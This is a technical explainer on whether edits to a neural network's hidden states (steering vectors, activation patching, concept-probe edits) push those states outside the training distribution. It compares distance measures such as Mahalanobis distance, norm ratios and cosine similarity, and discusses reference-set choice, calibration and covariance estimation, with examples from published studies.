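# Measuring how far edited hidden states lie from the training activation distribution

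## Edited hidden states and what it means to leave the training distribution

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, to the next. Researchers often edit a hidden state and run the remaining layers on the result, to study the network or control its output. For instance, a doctor might correct a chest X-ray classifier that has missed a fracture, or a developer might make a language model's tone warmer. Training fits the later layers to hidden states that ordinary inputs produce, but an edit can create a state unlike any of these. The network may then produce nonsense, or reach a sensible answer through computations it never performs on ordinary inputs. Measuring how far an edited state lies from ordinary ones can help researchers notice this risk. The usual measures come from statistics and from work on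 out-of-distribution detection, the problem of recognising data unlike a model's training data.

### Hidden states and common edits

A network can be split at some layer into two parts. The first part turns an input x into a hidden state h, a vector that may have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and the second, g, turns h into the output g(h). In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own hidden state at every layer. The representation that passes between transformer layers is usually called the *residual stream*, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains, and many edits happen there. An edit's site is its layer and token position. A natural state is one that an ordinary input produces with no edit.

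One kind of edit starts from a concept that a person can name, such as "fracture". Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, wanted doctors to be able to correct a classifier in such terms without rebuilding it. They first train a concept probe q, a small model that reads concept values from a hidden state, on a modest set of labelled examples. Given the values c′ that the user wants, they would ideally find the state closest to h at which the probe reads exactly c′. In practice they solve a softer problem:

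h′ = the state h̃ that minimises λ · L(q(h̃), c′) + d(h, h̃)

Here L is the probe's loss on the desired concepts, d is a distance (Euclidean in the main experiments), and λ > 0 sets the weight of agreement with the probe relative to closeness to the original state. An optimiser searches for h′, and the rest of the network then computes g(h′). On synthetic data, most edited states stayed close to the originals at λ = 0.2, but many fell outside the originals' range at λ = 0.4.

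The distance term in this formula keeps h′ near the original state but does not account for where natural states lie as a group, so it does not ensure that h′ stays in the training distribution. With a linear probe and Euclidean distance, the solution moves h only along the directions in the probe's weights, because the loss does not change in any other direction. If natural states hardly vary along those directions, even a short step is a large departure from the distribution.

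Steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden state without the search: h′ = h + m·v, where v is the direction and the number m is the strength. Editing a single concept with a linear probe is therefore similar to steering with a strength fitted to each input. A common choice of v is the difference between the mean hidden states of two contrasting groups of prompts. In language models, users often steer at every token position, so each steered state also depends on the steered states before it.

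Patching takes its new values from the model's hidden states on another input. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes versions that swap a whole layer, the output of one attention head or a single neuron. In distributed alignment search, a more elaborate version, researchers learn new coordinates for the hidden state, swap some of them, and convert back. Replacing the entire vector at a site always puts a natural state there, though it may fit badly with the unedited states at neighbouring tokens. A partial patch combines two natural states, and the result may resemble neither.

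### Meanings of "off-distribution"

People mean different things when they call an edited state off-distribution. The state may be *unreachable*, meaning that no input produces it. It may be *improbable*, in a region where natural states seldom fall. Or it may be *off-manifold*, meaning that it lies away from the activation manifold, a thin and possibly curved region near which natural states may gather. A distance score is a number meant to grow as a state becomes less like a reference set of natural states. Such a score usually tracks one of these properties better than the others.

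| Meaning | What is true of the edited state | Suitable scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachable | No input produces exactly this vector | A search for a matching input; distance to the nearest natural state as a graded substitute |
| Improbable | Natural states are rare in its neighbourhood | Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance from the mean by the natural spread; density models; many out-of-distribution detectors |
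| Off-manifold | It lies away from the thin region that natural states occupy | Reconstruction error, the part of a state that a compressing model fails to rebuild; distance to a flat patch fitted through nearby natural states |

Nearest-neighbour distance does double duty, because a state whose closest natural neighbours are far away probably also sits in a sparse region.

A hidden state can be far from the training distribution by one measure and close to it by another. Suppose natural states lie evenly around a circle in a plane. The centre is one radius away from every natural state, so it is clearly off the manifold. But it is also the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, lower than that of any natural state. Now suppose natural states lie along a straight line and bunch near its middle. A point far out on the line is very improbable, but a model that captures the line reconstructs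 that point perfectly. A single score can rule out only the kind of departure it measures, so it is not enough to show that an edit "stays in distribution".

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that each layer has a low-dimensional set M such that, for inputs the model handles stably, the hidden state lies within a small distance ε of M with probability at least 1 − δ. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for the low dimension. It estimates that hidden states in small GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models have an intrinsic dimension (roughly, the number of independent directions in which they vary locally) of about 15 to 22, inside spaces of 768 to 2,048 dimensions. It also reports that the states form clusters, so a single smooth surface may be too simple a description.

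Whether an edited state counts as divergent also depends on which natural states it is compared with. Grant and colleagues call an edited state divergent when it falls outside the support of the target class's natural states (the region they occupy). So an edit meant to turn class B into class A can produce a divergent state even if that state lies among the natural states of class B.

### Why edits leave the distribution

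Patching shows most clearly how an edit can move a hidden state outside the training distribution. Grant and colleagues consider hidden states with two coordinates, where the natural states of a class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Patching combines the first coordinate of one natural state, c + u, with the second coordinate of another, c + v, to give c + (u₁, v₂). The squared distance of this patched state from the centre is u₁² + v₂². Because both natural states lie in the disc, u₁² + u₂² ≤ r² and v₁² + v₂² ≤ r², but u₁² + v₂² can still exceed r². For example, if u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), the patched state is c + (r, r), which is √2·r from the centre, or about 41% beyond the edge of the disc.

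That is the worst case for a disc. If both states come independently and uniformly from the disc, the patch lands outside it with probability 1/2 − 4/π², or just under one in ten. Patches miss thinner sets much more often. If the natural states lie only on the rim, almost every patch misses it, with half landing inside the circle and half outside.

A set is closed under patching if any mixture of coordinates from two members is also a member. Grant and colleagues prove that a set has this property exactly when it is a product of coordinate ranges, so that every value one coordinate can take may occur with every combination of values the others can take. A product is clearly closed under patching. Conversely, if a set is closed, any combination of permitted values can be built by finding, for each coordinate, a member with the required value and patching these values in one at a time. Closure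 keeps every intermediate state in the set, so the final combination belongs to it too. If the set is also convex (it contains the straight segment between any two members), each range is an interval and the set is an axis-aligned box. A ball, an ellipsoid or a tilted box therefore contains two states that can be patched together to give a state outside it.

The main text of the paper states this more broadly than the proof supports, as if boxes were the only exception among all shapes. The four corners of a square are also closed under patching, and they are not a solid box. The practical lesson still holds, because the coordinates of a trained network can rarely take every combination of values. However, the result shows only that some patches escape, not how often they do.

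Steering moves hidden states out of the training distribution for a simpler reason. As m grows, the states h + m·v follow a straight line, which must eventually exit any bounded region. If the training states lie on a curved manifold, the line can leave it much sooner. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering along a straight line with steering along a fitted curve, on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along the curve moved the model's outputs smoothly and in order between adjacent concepts, while steering along the straight line took the outputs far from the curve they would otherwise follow. The distance from the manifold also need not grow steadily with m. In Xu and colleagues' picture, a steered line can leave the manifold and cross it again at another value of m.

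Departures also occur in practice. Grant and colleagues compared natural states with states produced by mean-difference edits, distributed alignment search and a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a hidden state from a few active features. With all three methods, the altered states were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other. They take this as evidence that departure is common, but rightly do not conclude that the methods are invalid.

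### The theorem on steered states and prompts

A much stronger result about unreachable states holds for language models, and it builds on a 2025 theorem by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that different prompts give different hidden states at the last token, with probability one over the random draw of the network's initial parameters. The exceptions, such as models in which two tokens have identical embeddings, occupy zero volume in parameter space.

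The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the parameters. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. One hand-built choice of parameters gives the two prompts different hidden states, which rules out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that no finite number of gradient descent steps can concentrate a spread-out distribution of parameters on a zero-volume set.

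Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, apply the same argument with a steered state in place of one of the natural ones. They study

G(Θ) = ‖ r′(Θ) − ( r(Θ) + v(Θ) ) ‖²

where Θ stands for the parameters, r′ is the natural state of some candidate prompt, r is the state just before the steering vector arrives, and v is a difference of mean hidden states. As an average of hidden states, v is itself an analytic function of Θ. It therefore suffices to find one setting of the parameters at which G is not zero, and Mishra and colleagues construct such settings case by case. It follows that a steered state almost surely matches the natural state of no prompt, at any token position. The same holds for a random steering vector. Even a vector designed to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

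The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The network is a decoder-only transformer with analytic activation functions, such as GELU or tanh.
- Its initial parameters come from a distribution with a density, and training takes finitely many gradient steps.
- Each of the two contrasting groups of prompts behind v has at least two members, with varied lengths and tokens.
- The arithmetic is exact, with no quantisation (rounding to a few bits).

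These conditions are mild for language models but leave gaps. According to *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025), networks with the common ReLU activation fall slightly outside the formal theory. In tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no two prompts with the same state at full or 8-bit precision, but found a few such collisions at 4 bits.

The theorem also assumes that inputs are sequences of discrete tokens, so it does not carry over as it stands to an image classifier. According to von Strauss, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) show in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that common building blocks of modern networks are generically surjective, meaning that every possible output has some input that produces it. This does not contradict the theorem, because they treat the blocks as maps between continuous spaces, and a continuum of inputs can fill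 a space that a list of prompts cannot. A state that no text can reach may therefore be reachable for someone who can feed the network arbitrary vectors.

Text generally cannot produce a steered state exactly, but knowing this is of little use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁶⁹⁸ possible prompts, which is still a finite number, and finitely many points take up no volume in a continuous space. A change in the ninth decimal place will therefore generally miss all the reachable states, just as a large change will. A whole-state patch is reachable at its own site by construction, however badly it suits its surroundings. Reachability therefore distinguishes between types of edit but does not measure their severity. Even matching natural states is delicate in practice. Mishra and colleagues had to accept inexact matches when they processed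 prompts in batches, because batching slightly alters the numerical results.

The theorem does not establish how close a steered state comes to a natural one, which Mishra and colleagues name as future work. A useful score has to measure that distance, because the later layers of a network usually respond similarly to nearly identical vectors. A steered state that differs from a natural one by a billionth is therefore seldom a reason to distrust an experiment, but a difference of many times the natural spread may well be.

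### Unusual states and unusual behaviour

The degree to which an edited hidden state departs from the training distribution doesn't show whether the network behaves differently because the state is unusual. For example, if the next layer multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W, an edit can add any vector n with Wn = 0. A long enough n makes the state extremely unusual but leaves the product unchanged, since W(h + n) = Wh. Liu and Chen (2026) point out in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that distance at the edited site responds to both harmless and misleading departures.

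*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports edits to hidden states in the language model Gemma 3 that bear on how confident the model claims to be. The edited vectors kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long. Edits at two adjacent token positions caused comparable drift but had markedly different effects on stated confidence, so generic disruption from drift is a poor explanation of the result. However, angle and length are coarse measures, and the reported floor of 0.99 is looser than the natural range, in which 90% of pairs had a similarity between 0.997 and 1.000. A small but consequential departure could therefore have gone undetected.

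We can measure how unusual an edited state is by comparing it with a reference set, but we have to run the rest of the network to find out whether its unusualness affects behaviour. A changed output is not enough to show this, since edits are normally meant to change the output. We need to compare the network's behaviour on the edited state with its behaviour on natural states that already have the desired concept value.

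## Choosing the natural states to compare with, and simple first checks

An edit can look harmless or extreme depending on the reference set. Researchers should therefore choose the set before they compute any scores, since it is easy to find one afterwards that gives a favorable result.

Two simple checks catch most bad choices of reference set, and neither needs an edit. The first is to score fresh natural states from the site and kind of prompt where the edit will happen. If many of them look extreme, the reference set is too narrow or comes from the wrong place. The second is to score natural states that should look extreme, such as states of the wrong class. The reference set is too broad if they look typical.

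### Layer, token position and prompts

Reference states have to come from the edited layer, because the norm (length) of hidden states usually grows with depth. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that the mean norm of the residual stream in a Gemma model rises from about 940 at the first layer to 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the last. A Euclidean distance of 1,000 is therefore more than the length of a typical state at the first layer, but about 2% of that length at the last. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) reports similar growth and subtracts each layer's mean state before comparing directions across layers. A reference set from the wrong layer is usually easy to spot, because its norms will not match those of unedited states at the edited layer.

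A wrong token position is harder to notice. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) steers language models towards truthful answers and weakens the steering on prompts unlike those it was fitted to. To detect such prompts, one version of the method measures the distance from a prompt's state to its 32nd nearest neighbour among reference states. The reference states came from TruthfulQA questions followed by answers, but the check ran at the end of the prompt, before any answer. In LLaMA3.1-8B, even the median TruthfulQA prompt was at the 96th percentile of the reference distances, and the median prompt from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was at the 99.2nd. Because these were so close, the results were sensitive to the cut-off. Raising it from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile allowed steering on maths prompts and cut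 accuracy on them from 47.5% to 11.6%.

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong et al., 2025) avoids this mismatch in its reference set by taking states from the last prompt token rather than the first answer token, because the two may follow different distributions. However, the method then applies the resulting limit at every position it steers, including generated tokens, where the mismatch may return.

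The reference prompts can be general text or examples of one task. General text suits an edit that users will apply to all kinds of input, but the check may then accept a state that no prompt from a particular task would produce. Task prompts make the check stricter, but it then also flags natural states from other kinds of text. Dalili and colleagues calibrated another score on 817 TruthfulQA prompts and applied it to unedited prompts, whose states are all natural, from four other datasets. In LLaMA3.1-8B its AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random outside prompt above a random TruthfulQA one) was 0.84 and 0.90 for two sets of factual questions, 0.98 for GSM8K (maths problems) and 1.00 for MMLU (a multiple-choice exam). Part of the difference between datasets comes from prompt format, since the maths and exam prompts included worked examples while the factual questions reused the TruthfulQA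 instruction. A task-specific reference set should therefore match the prompts whose states are edited in template as well as topic.

### All classes or only the target class

If an edit is meant to move a hidden state into a particular class, the edited state should be compared with natural states of that class. A reference set that pools all classes can make a state look normal even when it is impossible for the target class. Vogels and colleagues use only prompts on which the model already shows the behaviour they want to induce. But if the sample for the target class contains only clear-cut cases, or only one wording of the prompt, ordinary members of the class will look extreme.

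Small classes also have few states from which to estimate a mean and covariance (the spread of the coordinates and their correlations). *MahaVar* (2026) describes an out-of-distribution detector that computes a separate mean for each class but a single covariance shared by all. This needs less data, but if one class is much tighter than the others, the shared covariance will overstate its spread and make unusual states look too close to that class.

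### First tokens and extreme coordinates

In many language models, a few coordinates of the first token's hidden state reach extreme values, which can be several orders of magnitude above the usual scale. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed every vocabulary item at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of items produced such values. Periods and newlines can also produce them. The extreme values appear in an early layer and persist until late layers cancel them. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, they last from about the seventh layer to the final two.

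Even a small share of these states badly distorts a mean or a covariance. Suppose prompts have 100 tokens, and a coordinate has mean 1 and standard deviation 1 at ordinary tokens but equals 2,000 at the first. Pooling all the tokens gives a mean of about 21 and a standard deviation of about 199. If an edit sets this coordinate to 51 at an ordinary token, the new value is 50 standard deviations from the mean by the ordinary-token statistics, but only 0.15 by the pooled ones.

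The remedy is to leave first-token states out when the edit touches only later tokens, and to give them their own reference set when the edit also touches the first token, as steering at every position does. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that, beyond a certain layer, the first token's state points in almost the same direction whatever the input, so its reference set will be very narrow. Dropping the first token may not be enough, because other positions that attract outsized attention often carry extreme values too. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists newlines, periods, commas and words such as "the" and "of" among these positions. Any extreme states that remain will appear in a plot of the norms as a separate cluster far above the rest. Some architectures largely avoid the problem. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter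 models, adding a normalisation step at the output of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520.

### Calibration on held-out states

A raw distance of 3 can't be interpreted without distances for natural states to compare it with. Researchers therefore set aside some natural states, score them with the same procedure as the edited state, and report the percentage that score lower than the edited state. Dalili and colleagues use this percentile to control their steering, which fades once a prompt passes a chosen percentile and stops if the prompt scores higher than every reference state.

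The calibration states should not be used to fit the score. A state used to compute the mean lies slightly too close to it, and a state still in the reference set is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. All states from the same prompt should also go on the same side of the split, because they resemble one another. Dalili and colleagues have 5,918 question–answer pairs but only 817 questions, so they split the data by question. A random split of the pairs would have put near-copies on both sides. If a score looks well calibrated on the held-out part but flags far too many states from new prompts, this kind of leak is a likely cause.

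Suppose an X-ray classifier has hidden states with two coordinates. The first tracks evidence of a fracture, and the second tracks a metal plate that holds a broken bone together. Natural states without a fracture gather around (0, 0), because an unbroken bone has no plate. Natural states with a fracture have a first coordinate near 4 and a second anywhere from 0 to 4. A doctor changes "fracture" to "no fracture" on an image that shows a plate, and the edit moves the state from (4, 3) to (0, 3). The score is the Euclidean distance from the mean of the reference set.

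| Reference set | Mean | Scores of ten held-out natural states | Score of the edited state | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes, in equal numbers | (2, 1) | 1.4, 1.7, 1.7, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.5, 2.7, 3.1, 3.4 | 2.8 | 80th |
| "No fracture" only | (0, 0) | 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 | 3.0 | Above all ten |

The edited state does not stand out in the pooled comparison. When compared with the target class alone, it is further out than any natural state, because no natural state combines a plate with an unbroken bone.

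Ten calibration states are too few for a firm conclusion, because a new natural state would outscore all ten with probability 1 in 11. Reducing that probability to 1% takes at least 99 states. Covariance estimates and neighbour searches have their own sample size requirements. If a fresh draw of the same size noticeably changes the percentile, the sample is too small. The percentile also stops rising once the edited state passes the highest natural score, so it helps to report a ratio too. Here the edited state is 3.5 times as far from the class mean as the median held-out state.

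A cut-off at the 95th percentile, which Vogels and colleagues use, flags about 5% of natural states by design. An unedited text of 100 tokens would have a 99.4% chance of containing at least one flagged state if the tokens' scores were independent. When an edit covers many tokens, a fairer test compares the highest score in the edited text with the highest scores in natural texts of similar length.

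### Norm ratio and cosine

Three quick checks need little more than the edited state h′, the unedited state h and a sample of natural states:

- norm ratio: ρ = ‖h′‖ / ‖h‖
- cosine: c = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)
- relative size: ‖h′ − h‖ divided by the size of a typical natural change

The norm ratio ρ and the cosine c together determine the length of the edit relative to the original state, since (‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖)² = 1 + ρ² − 2ρc.

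How far a norm may move depends on the model and the layer. Dalili and colleagues measured the norms of last-token states for the 5,918 TruthfulQA pairs and divided the standard deviation of the norms by their mean. The table gives the lowest and highest values of this ratio across layers.

| Model | First three layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 7.2–13.4% | 1.7–8.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.4–12.3% | 3.5–8.1% |
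| Falcon-7B | 10.8–16.5% | 2.1–8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1–4.3% | 1.8–3.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.8–11.5% | 5.4–12.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.6–2.9% | 2.2–14.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 6.1–8.4% | 0.5–7.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.4–2.9% | 1.7–4.4% |

A state whose norm is 10% above average is nearly six standard deviations from the mean in the later layer of LLaMA3.1-8B where norms vary least, but less than one standard deviation away in the layer of GPT-OSS-20B where they vary most, so no single tolerance suits every site. These figures cover only last tokens on one dataset, and norms would vary far more in a sample that included first tokens.

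Comparing norms doesn't detect changes in direction. The steering method of Dalili and colleagues turns each state and then restores its original length, so the norm ratio is always 1. Yet when they steered LLaMA3.1-8B towards truthfulness without weakening the steering on unfamiliar prompts, the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 48.7% to 0.6%. A norm check can also raise a false alarm. In the common transformer design that Sun and colleagues describe, each block rescales a state to a fixed length before using it. Stretching a state without turning it therefore leaves the next block's rescaled input unchanged, although it reduces the relative weight of what later blocks add.

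The cosine measures direction, but a component common to all states can dominate it. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) finds that the average cosine between ordinary residual-stream states is well above zero in several models, including the GPT-2 family. Suppose every natural state is the sum of a shared vector of length 100 and an orthogonal, input-specific part of length 4. An edit that reverses the input-specific part still leaves a cosine of 0.997 with the original. Once the shared vector is subtracted from both states, the cosine is −1. The cosine is therefore worth reporting both before and after subtracting the mean.

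### The verbal-confidence study

The edits in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* kept cosines above 0.99 and norm ratios between 0.91 and 1.10. The paper compares the edits at layer 25 of Gemma 3 with natural variation among 3,000 trials at the same token position. The middle 90% of natural pairs had cosines from 0.997 or 0.998 (depending on the position) to 1.000, and norm ratios from 0.90 to about 1.10.

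The paper describes all the edits as "well within" natural variation, but its detailed results support this only for the milder ones. Each steering vector had 3% of the state's norm and was multiplied by a strength of 2 or 5. At strength 2 the cosines were 0.998 or 0.999, inside the natural range. At strength 5 they fell below it, to between 0.992 and 0.995. The gap looks small because the cosine changes slowly at small angles. A cosine of 0.992 corresponds to an angle of about 7 degrees and one of 0.998 to just under 4, so the stronger edit turned the state up to about twice as far as the edge of the natural range. The norm ratios stayed just inside their natural range.

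Even the milder edits could be less natural than they appear from these numbers. The baseline describes differences between pairs of natural states, and an edit no longer than such a difference can still move a state outside the region where natural states lie. Suppose natural states lie about 1 unit from their mean, in unrelated directions of a high-dimensional space. Two of them are then about 1.41 units apart. An edit of that length in another unrelated direction passes the pairwise check but puts the state about 1.73 units from the mean, where there may be no natural states.

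Cosine similarity can also miss a large shift along a direction in which natural states vary little. If natural states have norm 100 but a standard deviation of only 0.01 along some direction, a shift of 1 unit that way is a hundred standard deviations, yet the cosine between the original and edited states is still 0.99995.

Another experiment in the paper replaced a state with the average of 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence states. This edit had a cosine of 0.999 and a norm ratio of at least 0.995, so it looked like one of the most natural edits. The paper points out that such an average does not represent medium confidence, and real prompts may never produce a state like it. An unusually low distance from the mean can also be a warning, so both ends of the percentile scale are worth checking.

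These checks also cover only one site at a time. In the patching runs, the restored state was natural, but the answer tokens before it still had averaged embeddings. Measuring the norm or cosine at the patched token cannot reveal that mismatch.

### Steering vectors 77 and 26 times the natural change

The remaining quick check compares the length of an edit with that of the change the model makes naturally when it goes from one behaviour to the other. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, apply it to Qwen2.5-7B, which had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B, which had to translate English words into Spanish.

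Each prompt contained ten worked examples followed by a query. For every correct prompt, the researchers made a shuffled version with the same inputs, outputs and query, but with the outputs attached to the wrong inputs. The two prompts differ in little besides whether they demonstrate the task. The natural change is the distance between their hidden states at the final token after one chosen layer. The researchers built the steering vector from the average output of influential attention heads (three in Qwen, one in Llama) on 45 correct prompts. They then multiplied it by a strength that worked well on separate data (15 for Qwen, 10 for Llama).

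On 64 new prompts per model, the median natural change was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The steering vectors had norms of 210.80 and 20.22, 77 and 26 times as large. Shih and colleagues measured how far each edit, applied to the shuffled prompts, shifted the model's preference towards the right answer. They divided this shift by the shift from a much more extensive edit, which copied the final-token states of the correct prompt into the edited layer and every later one.

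| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector cut to the natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural state of the correct prompt, copied in at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Natural change, stretched to the steering vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Random direction of the same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The steering vector worked only at its unnatural length, and copying in the state that the model produces at that layer on the correct prompt had almost no effect. So the steering did not work by recreating the natural state there. Length alone does not explain the success either, since random vectors of the same length did much worse. In Llama, the steering vector was the only direction tried that clearly helped, whereas in Qwen several other meaningful directions did at least as well. Both settings were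 hand-picked because steering worked there, so this difference between the models may not hold in general.

Ratios like 77 and 26 depend heavily on the denominator. Twin prompts that share all their words give a strict standard, and their states may differ little at an early layer if the model represents the task elsewhere or only in later layers. The states of two unrelated prompts would probably lie further apart and give a smaller ratio. Shih and colleagues therefore call the edits unnatural only in comparison with the matched change, and do not estimate how probable the steered states are among all natural states.

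## Mahalanobis distance

Unlike the length of an edit, Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much natural states vary in each direction. For a hidden state h and a reference set with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is

D = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

With one coordinate, D is simply the number of standard deviations between the state and the mean. With several, it is the Euclidean distance from the mean after a change of coordinates that makes natural states vary equally in every direction, with no correlations. The eigenvectors of Σ, which are the principal components of the reference set, show how this works. If yᵢ is the state's displacement from the mean along the i-th eigenvector, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the natural variance in that direction, then

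D² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d

Suppose a hidden state has two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The natural variance is then 1.9 along the diagonal where the features rise together, and 0.1 along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. The states (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) lie on the first and second diagonals respectively, and both are 2.12 units from the mean. Their Mahalanobis distances are D = √(4.5/1.9) = 1.54 and D = √(4.5/0.1) = 6.71. If the natural states are Gaussian, about 31% have a larger D than the first state, but fewer than two in ten billion have a larger D than the second. Checking each feature separately would not reveal this difference, because both features are only 1.5 standard deviations from their means in either state. Edits that change one concept without changing the concepts that usually occur with it tend to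 produce states like the second.

The Mahalanobis distance D uses only the mean and covariance of the training activations, so all states on the same ellipsoid around the mean get the same score. *Genesis Steering* (2026), which proposes a way to choose steering vectors, assumes that such states are also equally common. This assumption fails when natural states form a curved or hollow shape. For example, if they form a ring, its centre has a D of zero even though no natural states lie there.

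### Typical values and cut-offs

D grows with the number of dimensions. If Σ is invertible and computed from the reference set, each of the d terms in D² averages 1 over that set, so D² averages d, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the data are Gaussian and d is large, nearly all natural states have a D close to √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. In 2,048 dimensions, a typical natural state therefore has a D near 45, and a state with a D of 10 would be unusually close to the mean.

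| Dimensions | Typical D (√d) | Share of Gaussian states with D above 2 | Cut-off that flags 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.6% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 13.5% | 2.45 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 94.7% | 4.3 |
| 2,048 | 45.3 | Practically all | 46.4 |
| 4,096 | 64.0 | Practically all | 65.2 |

Real networks can come close to these values. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) uses a large vision transformer whose final hidden state has 1,024 coordinates. Ordinary images most often had a D² of about 1,000, or a D of 32. Images from unfamiliar classes had a D² of about 2,800, or a D of 53.

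A cut-off for D should take dimension into account, but the default in one recent software library appears not to. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides tools for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. One tool responds to Grant and colleagues' warning that patching can create divergent states. It fits a Gaussian to the natural outputs of each attention or feed-forward sublayer, computes D for the patched output, and by default flags any D above 2 "in σ units". In the two models Nadaf tests, these outputs have 4,096 coordinates, and the paper mentions no reduction or rescaling for dimension. If the code works as the paper describes, it will flag almost every natural output, because a typical one has a D near 64.

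The flag also affects the tool's later verdicts. The tool labels a flagged patch "harmless" if the patch changes the reward difference between two answers by less than 10% of its original size, and "pernicious" otherwise. If the tool flags every patch, a patch counts as pernicious just because it has a large enough effect. The tool's reliability score, which is 1 minus the share of pernicious components, then falls as more components strongly affect the reward difference. Two of the library's three patching modes insert the sublayer's real output on another answer, so a well-calibrated score should seldom flag these patches. Nadaf reports no results from this tool, so none of the paper's findings depend on it.

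A cut-off of 2 would make sense for a standardised score, which is a state's D minus the mean D of held-out natural states, divided by the standard deviation of their D values. This cut-off flags roughly 2% of natural states if the scores are close to normally distributed. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) standardise scores this way, using training images, before adding up scores from different layers. A state's percentile among held-out states is a safer measure because it requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

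### Estimating the covariance

A covariance matrix computed from n states has rank at most n − 1, so it has no inverse when there are fewer states than dimensions. *Igeood* (2022) notes that detectors often use a pseudo-inverse instead. This is risky for edited states because the pseudo-inverse gives zero weight to every direction in which the sample doesn't vary. An edit can therefore move a state any distance in those directions without changing the Mahalanobis distance.

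Having more states than dimensions removes that problem but leaves another. For Gaussian data, the average D² of a new natural state is

d(n + 1) / (n − d − 2)

When the covariance is estimated from 4,096 reference states in 2,048 dimensions, new states from the same distribution have a Mahalanobis distance D of about 64, while the reference states have a D of about 45. Even with ten reference states per dimension, new states have a D of about 47.7. Most of them would exceed the theoretical 5% cut-off of 46.4, so the cut-off should come from held-out states scored with the same estimated covariance.

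*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) tests how the number of hidden states used to estimate the covariance affects the detection of requests a chatbot was not built for. The language model had 768-dimensional states and was trained on five examples of each kind of request. The detector's AUROC was 0.85 when the covariance was estimated from 60 states and 0.99 when it was estimated from about 30,000. Most of the gain came within the first 400 states, which is still too few for an invertible covariance matrix. A detector can therefore work well while leaving hundreds of directions unchecked, provided that unusual requests also differ in the directions it checks, but an edit may change the state only in the unchecked directions.

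Shrinkage makes the matrix invertible by mixing it with a simpler one:

Σ_α = (1 − α) Σ + α λ̄ I

Here λ̄ is the average variance per direction, I is the identity matrix and α is between 0 and 1. This raises small eigenvalues and lowers large ones. Talur and colleagues fixed α at 0.1, and also tried the Ledoit–Wolf method, which chooses α to minimise the expected squared error in the covariance matrix. The two gave almost the same results. A third option sets all the covariances to zero. The table shows the AUROC for several sets of requests.

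| Requests | States used for Σ | Pseudo-inverse | Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | Diagonal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad classes | 15 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ROSTD, all classes | 60 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| CLINC150, 5 per class | 750 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| CLINC150, 10 per class | 1,500 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

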